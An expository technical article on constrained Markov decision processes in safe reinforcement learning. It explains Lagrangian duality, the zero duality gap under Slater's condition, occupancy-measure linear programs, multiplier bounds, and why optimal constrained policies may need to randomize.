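# Strong duality, randomized policies and Lagrange multiplier dynamics in constrained Markov decision processes

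## Constrained decision problems and the price put on a cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, earns reward for them, and must keep some cost within a limit. For example, a robot may have to cross a room quickly without hitting the furniture too often, or a factory may have to earn as much as it can under a cap on emissions. The model is used in both operations research and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual way to solve it is to multiply the cost by a price, subtract the result from the reward, and search for the price at which the agent stays within the limit.

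The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). For problems with finitely many states, the book reduces the task to a linear program (an optimization whose objective and constraints are all linear), then uses a Lagrangian argument to derive a second linear program, the dual. Earlier, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994) set out the theory for discounted problems with countably many states, and *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) applied the Lagrangian approach to total costs. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who want agents to perform well within safety limits, later adopted the model. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes it as now the prevalent formalism in that field.

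### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). It then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions.

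Because both the policy and the world may involve chance, the same policy can produce many trajectories, and the agent's aim is an average over them. The discounted return of a policy is

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is the average over trajectories and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

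A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a), which accumulates in exactly the same way:

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The designer decides what counts as a cost. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks, a robot incurs cost when it enters a hazardous area, touches a fragile vase or hits a pillar, and in another group of tasks the cost depends on its speed. The designer also sets a budget d, the most that the average total cost may come to. The problem is then to

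maximize J(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A problem may have several costs with a budget for each, but one is enough to show how everything works. The answer can depend on the policy class, which is the set of policies we maximize over. The class might contain every randomized rule, only rules that pick one definite action in each state, or rules that remember the whole past.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

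The constraint is what makes the problem awkward. Methods for ordinary MDPs maximize one stream of reward, and they have no place for a side condition on another. The Lagrangian removes the side condition by charging for the cost instead:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. L falls by λ for each unit of cost above the budget and rises by λ for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary MDP problem with the modified reward r(s, a) − λc(s, a), because reward and cost add up along the trajectory with the same discount. The remaining term, λd, is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

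Let g(λ) be the highest value of L(π, λ) over all policies in the class. This is the dual function. It takes in a price and gives back the best score that any policy can reach at that price, whether or not the policy keeps to the budget. Let J* be the best reward of any policy that does keep to it. Then g(λ) is never below J*, whatever the price, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If π keeps to the budget, then λ(J_C(π) − d) ≤ 0, and so L(π, λ) ≥ J(π).
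2. Since g(λ) is a maximum over all policies, g(λ) ≥ L(π, λ) ≥ J(π), and taking the best such π gives g(λ) ≥ J*.

This fact is called weak duality, and it holds for any environment and policy class. For every multiplier λ ≥ 0, it gives an upper bound on the reward the agent can achieve within the budget. At λ = 0, the bound is the best reward without the constraint, which is usually far too high.

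The natural next step is to look for the price that gives the tightest bound. Call the lowest value of the dual function D*. Finding it is a fairly benign problem, because for each single policy L is a straight line in λ, and g, the upper envelope of those lines, is therefore convex: it has no false valleys in which a search could get stuck. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that the search also has only as many dimensions as there are constraints, however large the space of policies. (They write constraints as secondary rewards that must stay above a floor, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.)

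The duality gap is D* − J*, which weak duality guarantees is not negative. If the gap is positive, the maximum of the Lagrangian at every λ ≥ 0 exceeds the reward that any policy within the budget can earn. If it is zero, strong duality holds, and the tightest bound equals the constrained optimum. The gap can also be described through a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximize L and an opponent chooses λ to minimize it. Suppose the policy is chosen first. If it exceeds the budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than lower L to J(π), by setting λ = 0. The best policy therefore earns J*. If λ is chosen first, the outcome is D*, so under strong duality the order of moves does not change the outcome.

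Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for expected-cost problems with bounded rewards, provided that Slater's condition holds. The condition is that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. With a single budget d, this means that some policy π′ has slack s = d − J_C(π′) > 0. Slater's condition also bounds the best multiplier. Since g(λ) ≥ J(π′) + λs, g grows without limit as λ rises, so it reaches its minimum at a finite λ. That minimum is no greater than g(0), the best reward without any constraint, so the best multiplier is at most (g(0) − J(π′))/s, a bound that rises as the slack shrinks.

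### What the price measures

When strong duality holds, the best multiplier is a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable reward would rise if the budget were slightly larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calculates this price for a simulated factory that chooses each day how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy. A unit of output costs 2 to make and emits 3.0 tons of carbon dioxide with dirty energy, compared with 5 and 0.5 tons with clean energy. Without a carbon limit, the best policy earns a discounted profit of 273.0. Limiting discounted emissions to 30% of that policy's level lowers the best discounted profit to 186.4 and gives a shadow price of 1.20 per ton.

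The price of 1.20 per ton is the extra cost of switching one unit from dirty to clean energy, which is 3, divided by the 2.5 tons of carbon the switch avoids. At that price, a unit costs 5.60 with either source, including the carbon charge. At any lower price the factory would do better to use dirty energy for everything it makes, and at any higher price it would do better to use clean energy.

In most problems the right multiplier can't be calculated this way, and guessing it is hard. Paternain and colleagues observe that the multiplier on a constraint has no straightforward relation to the value that the resulting policy attains, so tuning it can be as hard as the learning problem itself. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each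 of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and traced the trade-off between return and cost. Both the best multiplier and the benefit of a looser cost limit depended heavily on the task. When a robot had to drive to a series of goals, relaxing the limit from 10 to 25 raised the return at the best fixed multiplier from 5.8 to 23.8 (with a cost of 25.5, slightly over the looser limit). When it had to circle inside a boundary, the same relaxation raised the return from 43.4 to 45.2, which is less than the spread between training runs at the tighter limit.

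For this reason most practitioners let the training procedure find λ. The algorithm improves the policy for a while at the current λ, estimates the policy's cost, raises λ if the cost is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below, and repeats. This works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting family of methods, described in *SGPC* (2026), includes PPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, where the first part of the name is the underlying algorithm and "Lag" refers to the Lagrange multiplier λ. Spoor and colleagues call automatic updating standard practice, and Rawat calls the PPO version the dominant method. New proposals in safe reinforcement learning routinely use one of these methods as a baseline. However, the multiplier tends to oscillate and overshoot, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) stress in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian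 Methods*, and the policy exceeds its budget during training.

### A choice between fast and slow

The smallest interesting constrained MDP has one state, one step and two actions. The agent chooses once, and the episode ends.

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 |

Fast alone exceeds the budget of 0.4. Slow alone earns nothing and uses none of the budget, so Slater's condition holds with a slack of 0.4. By the bound derived above, the optimal multiplier is at most (1 − 0)/0.4 = 2.5. The agent has no environment to explore and nothing to learn about the future, so any difficulty in this example comes from the constraint and the set of policies available to the agent.

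### Three ways to state a safety requirement

So far the constraint has been on an average, which is the most common choice. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) distinguish seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Three forms matter most for what the Lagrangian can and cannot do.

An expected-cost constraint limits the average total cost over trajectories:

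E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad trajectory, for instance one that enters an unsafe state at any step up to a final step T:

P( sₜ is unsafe for some t ≤ T ) ≤ δ.

"Bad" can also mean that the total cost of the trajectory exceeds some threshold, a version that *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives.

A state-wise constraint demands that a condition hold at every step of every trajectory:

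c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w for all t.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many critical requirements outside the laboratory have this last form. For example, a self-driving car must never collide, and a good record on earlier trips does not make a collision acceptable. Similarly, a robot holding a glass may release it only over a stable surface.

The three constraints can permit very different behavior, as an example from driving shows. Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends too close to the vehicle ahead, with no discounting within a trip. The expected-cost constraint allows an average of one such second per trip. The chance constraint allows tailgating of any length on at most 2% of trips. The state-wise constraint allows no tailgating on any trip.

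| How the car drives | Expected cost (at most 1 second) | Chance (at most 2% of trips) | State-wise (never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgates for 10 seconds on 5% of trips | Passes: 0.5 seconds | Fails: 5% | Fails |
| Tailgates for 200 seconds on 1% of trips | Fails: 2 seconds | Passes: 1% | Fails |
| Tailgates for 1 second on 1% of trips | Passes: 0.01 seconds | Passes: 1% | Fails |

The average is the same for ten bad seconds on one trip as for one bad second on each of ten trips. The chance constraint depends on how many trips are bad, regardless of how bad each one is. Neither constraint implies the other at these limits. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and also note that they are not equivalent.

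The probability of at least one unsafe second never exceeds the expected number of unsafe seconds. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a chance constraint with a stricter one on expected cost. Here, the stricter constraint would limit the average to 0.02 unsafe seconds per trip. Any policy that satisfies this constraint meets the 2% limit, but the constraint also rules out the car in the second row, which meets the 2% limit while averaging two unsafe seconds.

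The probability of a bad trajectory is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 on bad trajectories and 0 on good ones. Mestres and colleagues use this to write both constraints in one general form. The total in an expected-cost constraint is a sum of separate costs, one per step, which is what allowed the Lagrangian to fold cost into reward. The 0-or-1 quantity instead depends on the trajectory as a whole, so a second unsafe moment adds nothing once the first has occurred.

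State-wise constraints are the strictest of the three when the permitted cost w is zero and costs cannot be negative, since a trajectory that never incurs a cost satisfies any budget. This no longer follows when w is positive. For example, an electric car could stay under a cap on its power draw at every moment and still exceed its total energy budget, emptying its battery before the next charging station.

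An average cost can hide much worse episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports an example in which a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. During training, a Lagrangian method had a mean safety cost of 16.65 per episode, but in the worst tenth of episodes the cost was 51 or more, about three times the mean. For road traffic, *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods that constrain only expected violations leave the probability of reaching an unsafe state unacceptably high.

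## Why expected-cost problems have no duality gap

Weak duality shows that the lowest value of the dual function is at least the constrained optimum, but it doesn't bound the difference. When the two are equal, the usual reason is that the problem is convex. A convex problem has a concave objective, meaning that a point halfway between two solutions scores at least the average of their scores, and a convex feasible set, meaning that every point between two permitted solutions is also permitted. A constrained MDP seems to lack both properties.

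Consider a corridor with two junctions. The agent turns right at the first junction with probability p. If it does, it reaches the second, where it turns right with probability q. Two right turns earn a reward of 1 and anything else earns nothing, so the expected reward (ignoring the discount) is pq. Always turning right earns 1 and never turning right earns 0, but the policy halfway between them, p = q = 1/2, earns only 1/4, which is less than their average of 1/2. The expected reward is therefore not concave in the policy. Now suppose that two right turns also incur a cost of 1, and the budget for expected cost is 0.1. The policies p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1 incur no cost, but the policy halfway between them has an expected cost of 1/4, so the set of policies within the budget is not convex. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove with another small example, in *Convergence and Sample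 Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, that a constrained MDP can have both a non-concave reward and a non-convex set of feasible policies.

The problem comes from averaging the action probabilities one state at a time. Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin at the start of the episode, then turns right at every junction if it lands heads and at none if it lands tails. This mixture policy earns 1/2. Over many episodes, the agent turns right at the first junction half the time, and always turns right at the second junction if it reaches it. A single policy with p = 1/2 and q = 1 produces the same frequencies and also earns 1/2. So we should average how often the agent takes each action in each state.

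### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the episode ended after each step with probability 1 − γ, μ(s, a) would be the probability that the agent took action a in state s on the last step.

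The return is a sum over time of expected rewards, and we can regroup that sum by state and action:

(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

(1 − γ) J_C(π) = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a),

where the sums run over all state-action pairs. The policy affects reward and cost only through μ, and both are linear in μ. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, make the same change of variables because the return is a non-linear function of the policy.

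Not every list of shares is possible, since an agent can't spend time in a state without getting there. Let ρ(s) be the probability that an episode starts in state s. Separating the first step from the later ones in the definition of μ gives one equation for each state, known as a flow constraint:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the share of time spent in s. On the right, the first term accounts for episodes that start in s and the second for arrivals from elsewhere.

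Conversely, any non-negative μ that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. To read the policy back, divide the share of each action by the share of its state:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′).

In a state with a share of zero, the policy can choose any action. In the corridor, this formula turns the half-and-half blend into p = 1/2 and q = 1, because right turns take up all the time spent at the second junction. The formula also works in general. When the policy π that it produces is held fixed, the flow constraints become a system with one unknown per state, which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The original μ and the true occupancy measure of π both solve this system, so they are equal.

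The constrained MDP is therefore equivalent to this linear program:

maximize Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) over μ ≥ 0,

subject to the flow constraints and Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d.

The linear program has one unknown per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality per budget. The occupancy measures form a polytope, so any weighted average of them is also an occupancy measure.

The derivation of the flow constraints did not depend on the form of the policy, so even a policy that uses the entire history satisfies them. The formula above then gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same reward and cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a tutorial on the finite case, uses this argument to prove that memory gives the agent no advantage here.

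The argument depends on reward and cost having the same discount factor. With two different factors, a policy has two occupancy measures, and a single linear program no longer describes the problem. The tutorial cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg, which shows that with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor, even checking whether the constraints are compatible is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

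The main reason to use multiplier methods instead of solving the linear program directly is that writing down the program requires the transition probabilities, and multiplier methods do not need them. Bai and colleagues point out that a learning agent does not have these probabilities in realistic environments. Linear programming duality explains why the multiplier formulation has the same optimal value as the original problem.

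### Equal values in the finite case

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value whenever the first has an optimal solution. Here the dual assigns a number V(s) to each state and chooses λ ≥ 0 so as to

minimize Σₛ ρ(s) V(s) + λd,

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a.

For fixed λ, the inequalities force V(s) to be at least the best return from state s with reward r − λc, and the smallest V that satisfies them equals this return. Minimizing over V therefore gives the best return for this reward plus λd, which is the dual function g(λ). Minimizing over λ as well gives D*. Since the two linear programs have the same value, D* = J*.

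A finite problem has no duality gap as long as some policy stays within the budget, even if none stays strictly under it, so Slater's condition is not needed. Altman likewise shows that the primal and dual linear programs for total-cost problems have no gap under suitable conditions.

A similar argument works when the objective is long-run average reward per step, without discounting. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies problems in which the agent can travel between any two states, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good under any policy. Policies that depend only on the current state may miss parts of the polytope's boundary, but they reach its interior and all its corners. This is enough for the constrained problem and the linear program to have the same optimal value, so strong duality again follows from linear programming.

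### The proof for continuous states and actions

A robot's position and the forces in its motors vary continuously, so its problem has no finite linear program. Paternain and colleagues prove strong duality for this case, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. They take states and actions from compact (closed and bounded) sets and allow any policy that gives a probability distribution over actions in each state.

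Their proof relies on the perturbation function J*(b), which gives the best reward of any policy that meets the budget b, meaning J_C(π) ≤ b. If no policy does, J*(b) = −∞. The original optimum J* is J*(d). The argument below is for a single budget.

1. Take two budgets b₁ and b₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures μ₁ and μ₂. For a weight w between 0 and 1, form the blend wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂. By a theorem of Vivek Borkar from 1988, the set of occupancy measures is convex here too, so some policy π has this blend as its occupancy measure.
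2. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. So π costs at most wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂ and earns wJ*(b₁) + (1 − w)J*(b₂). The best policy at the blended budget earns at least that much, which makes J*(b) a concave function of b.
3. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at b = d and nowhere passes below it. By Slater's condition, the budget could shrink slightly and some policy would still meet it. The point d is therefore not at the edge of the feasible range, and the line is not vertical. Call its slope λ. It can't be negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward. So J*(b) ≤ J* + λ(b − d) for every b.
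4. Take any policy π and set b = J_C(π). Then J(π) ≤ J*(b) ≤ J* + λ(J_C(π) − d), which rearranges to L(π, λ) ≤ J*. This holds for every policy, so g(λ) ≤ J*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, and the duality gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues cover steps 3 and 4 by citing the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a standard result of convex analysis. Their proof shows that the optimal return is concave in the budget, which is sufficient even though the return is still non-concave in the policy, as it was in the corridor.

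Steps 1 and 2 rely on one occupancy measure to determine both reward and cost, so a gap could arise when this fails. Suppose the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and wants good results in the worst case. The value that is worst for reward may differ from the value that is worst for cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives such an example with a positive duality gap, which vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. Chance constraints can also produce a gap, depending on the policy class.

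### What Slater's condition adds

Paternain and colleagues list Slater's condition among the requirements for a zero duality gap, although the finite case did not need it. More basically, the condition guarantees that some finite multiplier attains the minimum of the dual function. *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) illustrates this for systems with deterministic dynamics. Suppose an agent must use exactly its budget. We can write this as two constraints, one that forbids spending more and one that forbids spending less. No policy can satisfy both strictly, so Slater's condition fails. Under the paper's compactness assumptions, the duality gap is still zero, but a finite minimizing multiplier is no longer guaranteed.

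*LOLLA* (2026), which trains an agent to choose transmission settings for a radio link, likewise derives the zero gap from the convexity and compactness of the set of occupancy measures, and uses Slater's condition to show that suitable multipliers exist. The condition is easy to check here because a policy that always picks the most cautious setting strictly satisfies the constraint. For impulse control, where a controller intervenes only at chosen moments, *Primal-dual programs for the constrained optimal impulse control* (2025) assumes Slater's condition and a weak form of continuity, and obtains both a zero gap and a multiplier that attains the minimum.

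Slater's condition also limits how large the multiplier can be. Strong duality tightens the earlier bound, because the lowest value of the dual function is now J*, which takes the place of g(0). For a best multiplier λ* and any policy π′ with slack,

λ* ≤ (J* − J(π′)) / slack.

Ding and colleagues prove this form. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which gives the cruder bound 1/((1 − γ) · slack) in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024). A designer can calculate this cruder bound before training. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 5, for example, the multiplier never needs to exceed 20. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also takes strong duality from an earlier theorem and then uses Slater's condition to bound the multiplier.

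Ding and colleagues' algorithm searches for λ between 0 and twice the cruder bound. The doubling lets them bound how far a policy exceeds its budget. By step 3 of the proof, a policy that exceeds the budget by x can earn a reward at most λ*x above J*. If subtracting a penalty of C per unit of excess, with C at least 2λ*, leaves the policy's reward no more than δ below J*, then (C − λ*)x ≤ δ, so x is at most 2δ/C.

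The bound on the multiplier also helps when an agent can't observe the full state and must act on its last l observations. The cost computed in this simplified problem may differ from the true cost by an error that depends on l. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tightens the budget by the size of the error, so that any policy that meets the tighter budget also meets the real one. The tighter budget reduces the reward, but the bound on λ* limits the loss. If the original slack is more than twice the error, the loss shrinks to zero as l grows.

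### The fast/slow example and the meaning of the price

The choice between fast and slow is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability of choosing fast. Reward and cost both equal p and the budget is 0.4, so the Lagrangian is

L = p − λ(p − 0.4) = (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ.

If λ is below 1, the best choice is p = 1. If λ is above 1, it is p = 0. The dual function is therefore

g(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.4λ.

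| Multiplier λ | Best choice at that price | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Fast | 0.7 |
| 1 | Fast, slow or any mix | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | Slow | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | Slow | 1.0 |

The minimum of the dual function is 0.4, at λ = 1. The best policy within the budget chooses fast with probability 0.4 and earns 0.4, so the duality gap is zero. The tighter Slater bound on the multiplier is (0.4 − 0)/0.4 = 1, which equals the optimal multiplier, while weak duality gives a bound of 2.5.

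At λ = 1 every policy has the same Lagrangian value, including the one that always chooses fast and exceeds the budget, so knowing the optimal multiplier is not enough to identify an optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) stress in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even though the duality gap is zero.

If the budget were zero, g(λ) would be max(0, 1 − λ), which is minimized at every λ ≥ 1. The duality gap would still be zero, but the optimal multipliers would have no upper bound because no policy would satisfy the constraint with slack.

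In this example, the multiplier measures how much reward the agent gains per unit of extra budget. With a budget b between 0 and 1, the agent can choose fast with probability b, so J*(b) = b. Each extra unit of budget therefore adds one unit of reward, and λ = 1. Beyond b = 1, the agent already chooses fast every time, so extra budget adds no reward and λ falls to 0.

The best multiplier is the slope of the line in step 3. Where the curve J*(b) is smooth, this slope is the shadow price described earlier. For larger budget changes, the slope only bounds the effect. Because the curve lies on or below the line, loosening the budget by x gains at most λ*x in reward, and tightening it by x loses at least λ*x. Because the curve is concave, each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before.

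Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, compared constraints' multipliers with the reward gained by removing them. They trained a simulated agent to navigate around five obstacles, with a separate safety constraint for each. The multipliers at the end of training ranged from 1.128 to 2.835. The researchers then removed one constraint at a time and retrained the agent. Reward rose most for the obstacle with the largest multiplier and least for the one with the smallest. The theory did not guarantee this ordering, because it gives only an upper bound on the gain from a change as large as dropping a constraint, but the result comes from a single task. When the researchers fixed all five multipliers at 1.128, the agent did not reach the required level of safety. When they fixed them all at 2.835, it was safe but received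 less reward than with separate multipliers.

### Policies that a neural network can represent

The proof assumes the agent can use any policy, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of them. The occupancy measures of those policies need not form a convex set, and as *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* notes, strong duality does not hold in general for a restricted class of policies.

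Paternain and colleagues show that the damage is small if the class is rich enough. They suppose that for every policy π the network can produce a policy whose action probabilities differ from those of π by at most ε in each state, where the difference is the sum (or integral) of the absolute differences over actions. One might worry that small errors compound over an endless run, but discounting contains them. Let E be the total difference between the two occupancy measures. The network's choice of action contributes at most ε, and the difference inherited from earlier steps contributes at most γE. So E ≤ ε + γE, which gives

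E ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the error is at most 100ε. Any two occupancy measures differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.02.

From this, Paternain and colleagues bound the lowest value of the dual function over network policies, D_θ. Suppose that rewards are at most B in size and costs at most B_C. Then

J* ≥ D_θ ≥ J* − (B + λ_ε B_C) ε / (1 − γ),

where λ_ε is the best multiplier for a budget tightened by B_C ε/(1 − γ). In this formula the returns, costs and budget are all on the scale of the occupancy measure, that is, multiplied by 1 − γ. On the original scale, the errors in reward and cost pick up a further factor of 1/(1 − γ).

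The theorem compares D_θ with the best reward of an unrestricted policy. The same tools bound the duality gap of the network's own problem, which is the difference between D_θ and the best reward of a network policy within the budget. Suppose the network approximates the best unrestricted policy for the tightened budget. The approximation error raises the cost by at most the margin, so the network policy meets the original budget. By the supporting line of step 3, tightening the budget lowers the reward by at most λ_ε B_C ε/(1 − γ), and the approximation lowers it by at most a further Bε/(1 − γ). The best reward of a network policy within the budget is therefore at least the lower bound above. This reward and D_θ both lie between that bound and J*, so they differ by at most (B + λ_ε B_C) ε/(1 − γ).

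In practice, ε may not be small. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most of the networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy is usually a single bell curve, so it can't represent, for instance, a driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but never drives straight at it. A larger network would not help, because the restriction comes from the shape of the output distribution.

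A more serious omission is that training by gradient steps may settle on a policy that is only locally best, whereas the dual function is defined by the best policy at each multiplier λ. Paternain and colleagues assume that, at every λ, the learning algorithm comes within some δ of the maximum of the Lagrangian. Their search for the multiplier then ends with a dual function value that exceeds J* by at most δ plus terms for the step size and the accuracy of the search. In support of the assumption, they cite the good performance of reinforcement learning algorithms. Ding and colleagues object that this leaves open how to solve the non-convex problem.

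A small experiment by Paternain and colleagues shows both effects. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, and a constraint limited its use. When they computed the best path exactly for each value of the multiplier, the duality gap vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step for each value instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. They also forced groups of neighboring squares to share the same action probabilities. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn the task.

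For finite problems, Ding and colleagues prove that gradient steps can find the global optimum. They give the policy a separate parameter for every state-action pair and update it with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how the parameters affect the action probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reward averaged over T rounds of training falls short of J* by at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), regardless of the number of states. The guarantee does not cover the last iterate. The bound is also loose. At γ = 0.99 it equals 70,000/√T, but no return can exceed 100, so the bound is trivial until T exceeds 490,000.

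For restricted policy classes, Ding and colleagues obtain the same rate plus an approximation error that depends on how well the class represents good policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, study log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of chosen features determines the probability of each action. To bring the last iterate within α of the optimum, they assume an approximation error of order α⁴, which is about 0.0001 for α = 0.1, up to constants. The earlier results that they compare require an even smaller error, of order α⁶ to α¹⁶.

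## Why the best policy may have to randomize

Strong duality depends on the set of occupancy measures being convex, and only randomized policies can produce some of the measures in that set. In the choice between fast and slow, the best policy within the budget of 0.4 chooses fast with probability 0.4 and earns 0.4. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so it can stay within the budget only by choosing slow, which earns 0.

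Banning randomization leaves the dual function unchanged, because at every λ either fast or slow alone maximizes the Lagrangian. The minimum of the dual function is therefore still 0.4, but the best reward within the budget falls to 0. This leaves a duality gap of 0.4, which is exactly the reward the agent loses by giving up randomization. The dual function is also unchanged in any other finite problem, because maximizing the Lagrangian at a fixed λ is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimum.

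With a budget of 0.99, the randomized policy earns 0.99 and the deterministic one still earns 0. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that the loss from requiring a deterministic policy can equal the whole difference in value between the best and worst policies.

The right probability also depends on the distribution of starting states, which an unconstrained agent could ignore. Suppose the agent faces the choice in only half of its episodes, and the other half end at once with no reward or cost. It can then choose fast in 80% of the episodes where it has the choice and still have an average cost of 0.4. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal for every distribution of starting states. Dolgov and Durfee (2006) note in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* that constrained problems generally have no such policy.

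### How many decisions need a coin

The agent usually needs very little randomization. With m budgets, some optimal policy uses at most m actions more than a deterministic policy would. The linear program over occupancy measures shows why:

1. Take an optimal occupancy measure and drop the states that it never visits. Turn each budget into an equation by adding an unknown for the unspent part. If n states remain, there are n + m equations.
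2. Suppose that more than n + m unknowns are positive. Then there are more of them than equations, so we can shift them along some direction without breaking any equation. Small shifts forward and backward both keep them positive. Neither can raise the reward, because the solution was already optimal, so the reward must stay constant along this direction.
3. Keep shifting until one unknown reaches zero. This must happen, because the shares of time always add up to 1. Repeat until at most n + m unknowns are positive, dropping any state that has lost all its time, along with its equation.
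4. Each visited state needs at least one positive share, for the action that the agent takes there. That leaves at most m for additional actions.

A basic solution of the linear program, the kind that the standard simplex method returns, always has this property. With no budgets, m is zero and the policy is deterministic, which is how Dolgov and Durfee explain the deterministic optimum of an ordinary MDP. With one budget, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, between two actions. With three, it might randomize between two actions in each of three states, or among four actions in a single state. A budget that is not fully spent uses up one of the positive unknowns, so only fully spent budgets can require extra actions.

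Versions of this result appeared over several decades. Derman's 1970 textbook had already covered finite-state problems when Beutler and Ross (1985) studied a limit on long-run average cost in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*. They proved that if some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, there is an optimal policy that tosses a biased coin at each step to choose between two deterministic policies. A note added in proof strengthened the result, showing that randomization is needed in at most one state. Ross (1989) extended this to K constraints, with randomization in at most K states, in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extended the bound to countably many states. For discounted problems with countably many states, Feinberg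 and Shwartz (1996) proved the bound of m extra actions in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*.

A policy that randomizes in only one state may still randomize infinitely often, since the agent may keep returning to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz show that another optimal policy randomizes only during an initial period and then follows a fixed deterministic rule forever. The number of budgets limits how much this policy randomizes along any trajectory. A similar result in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) covers rewards and costs with different discount factors.

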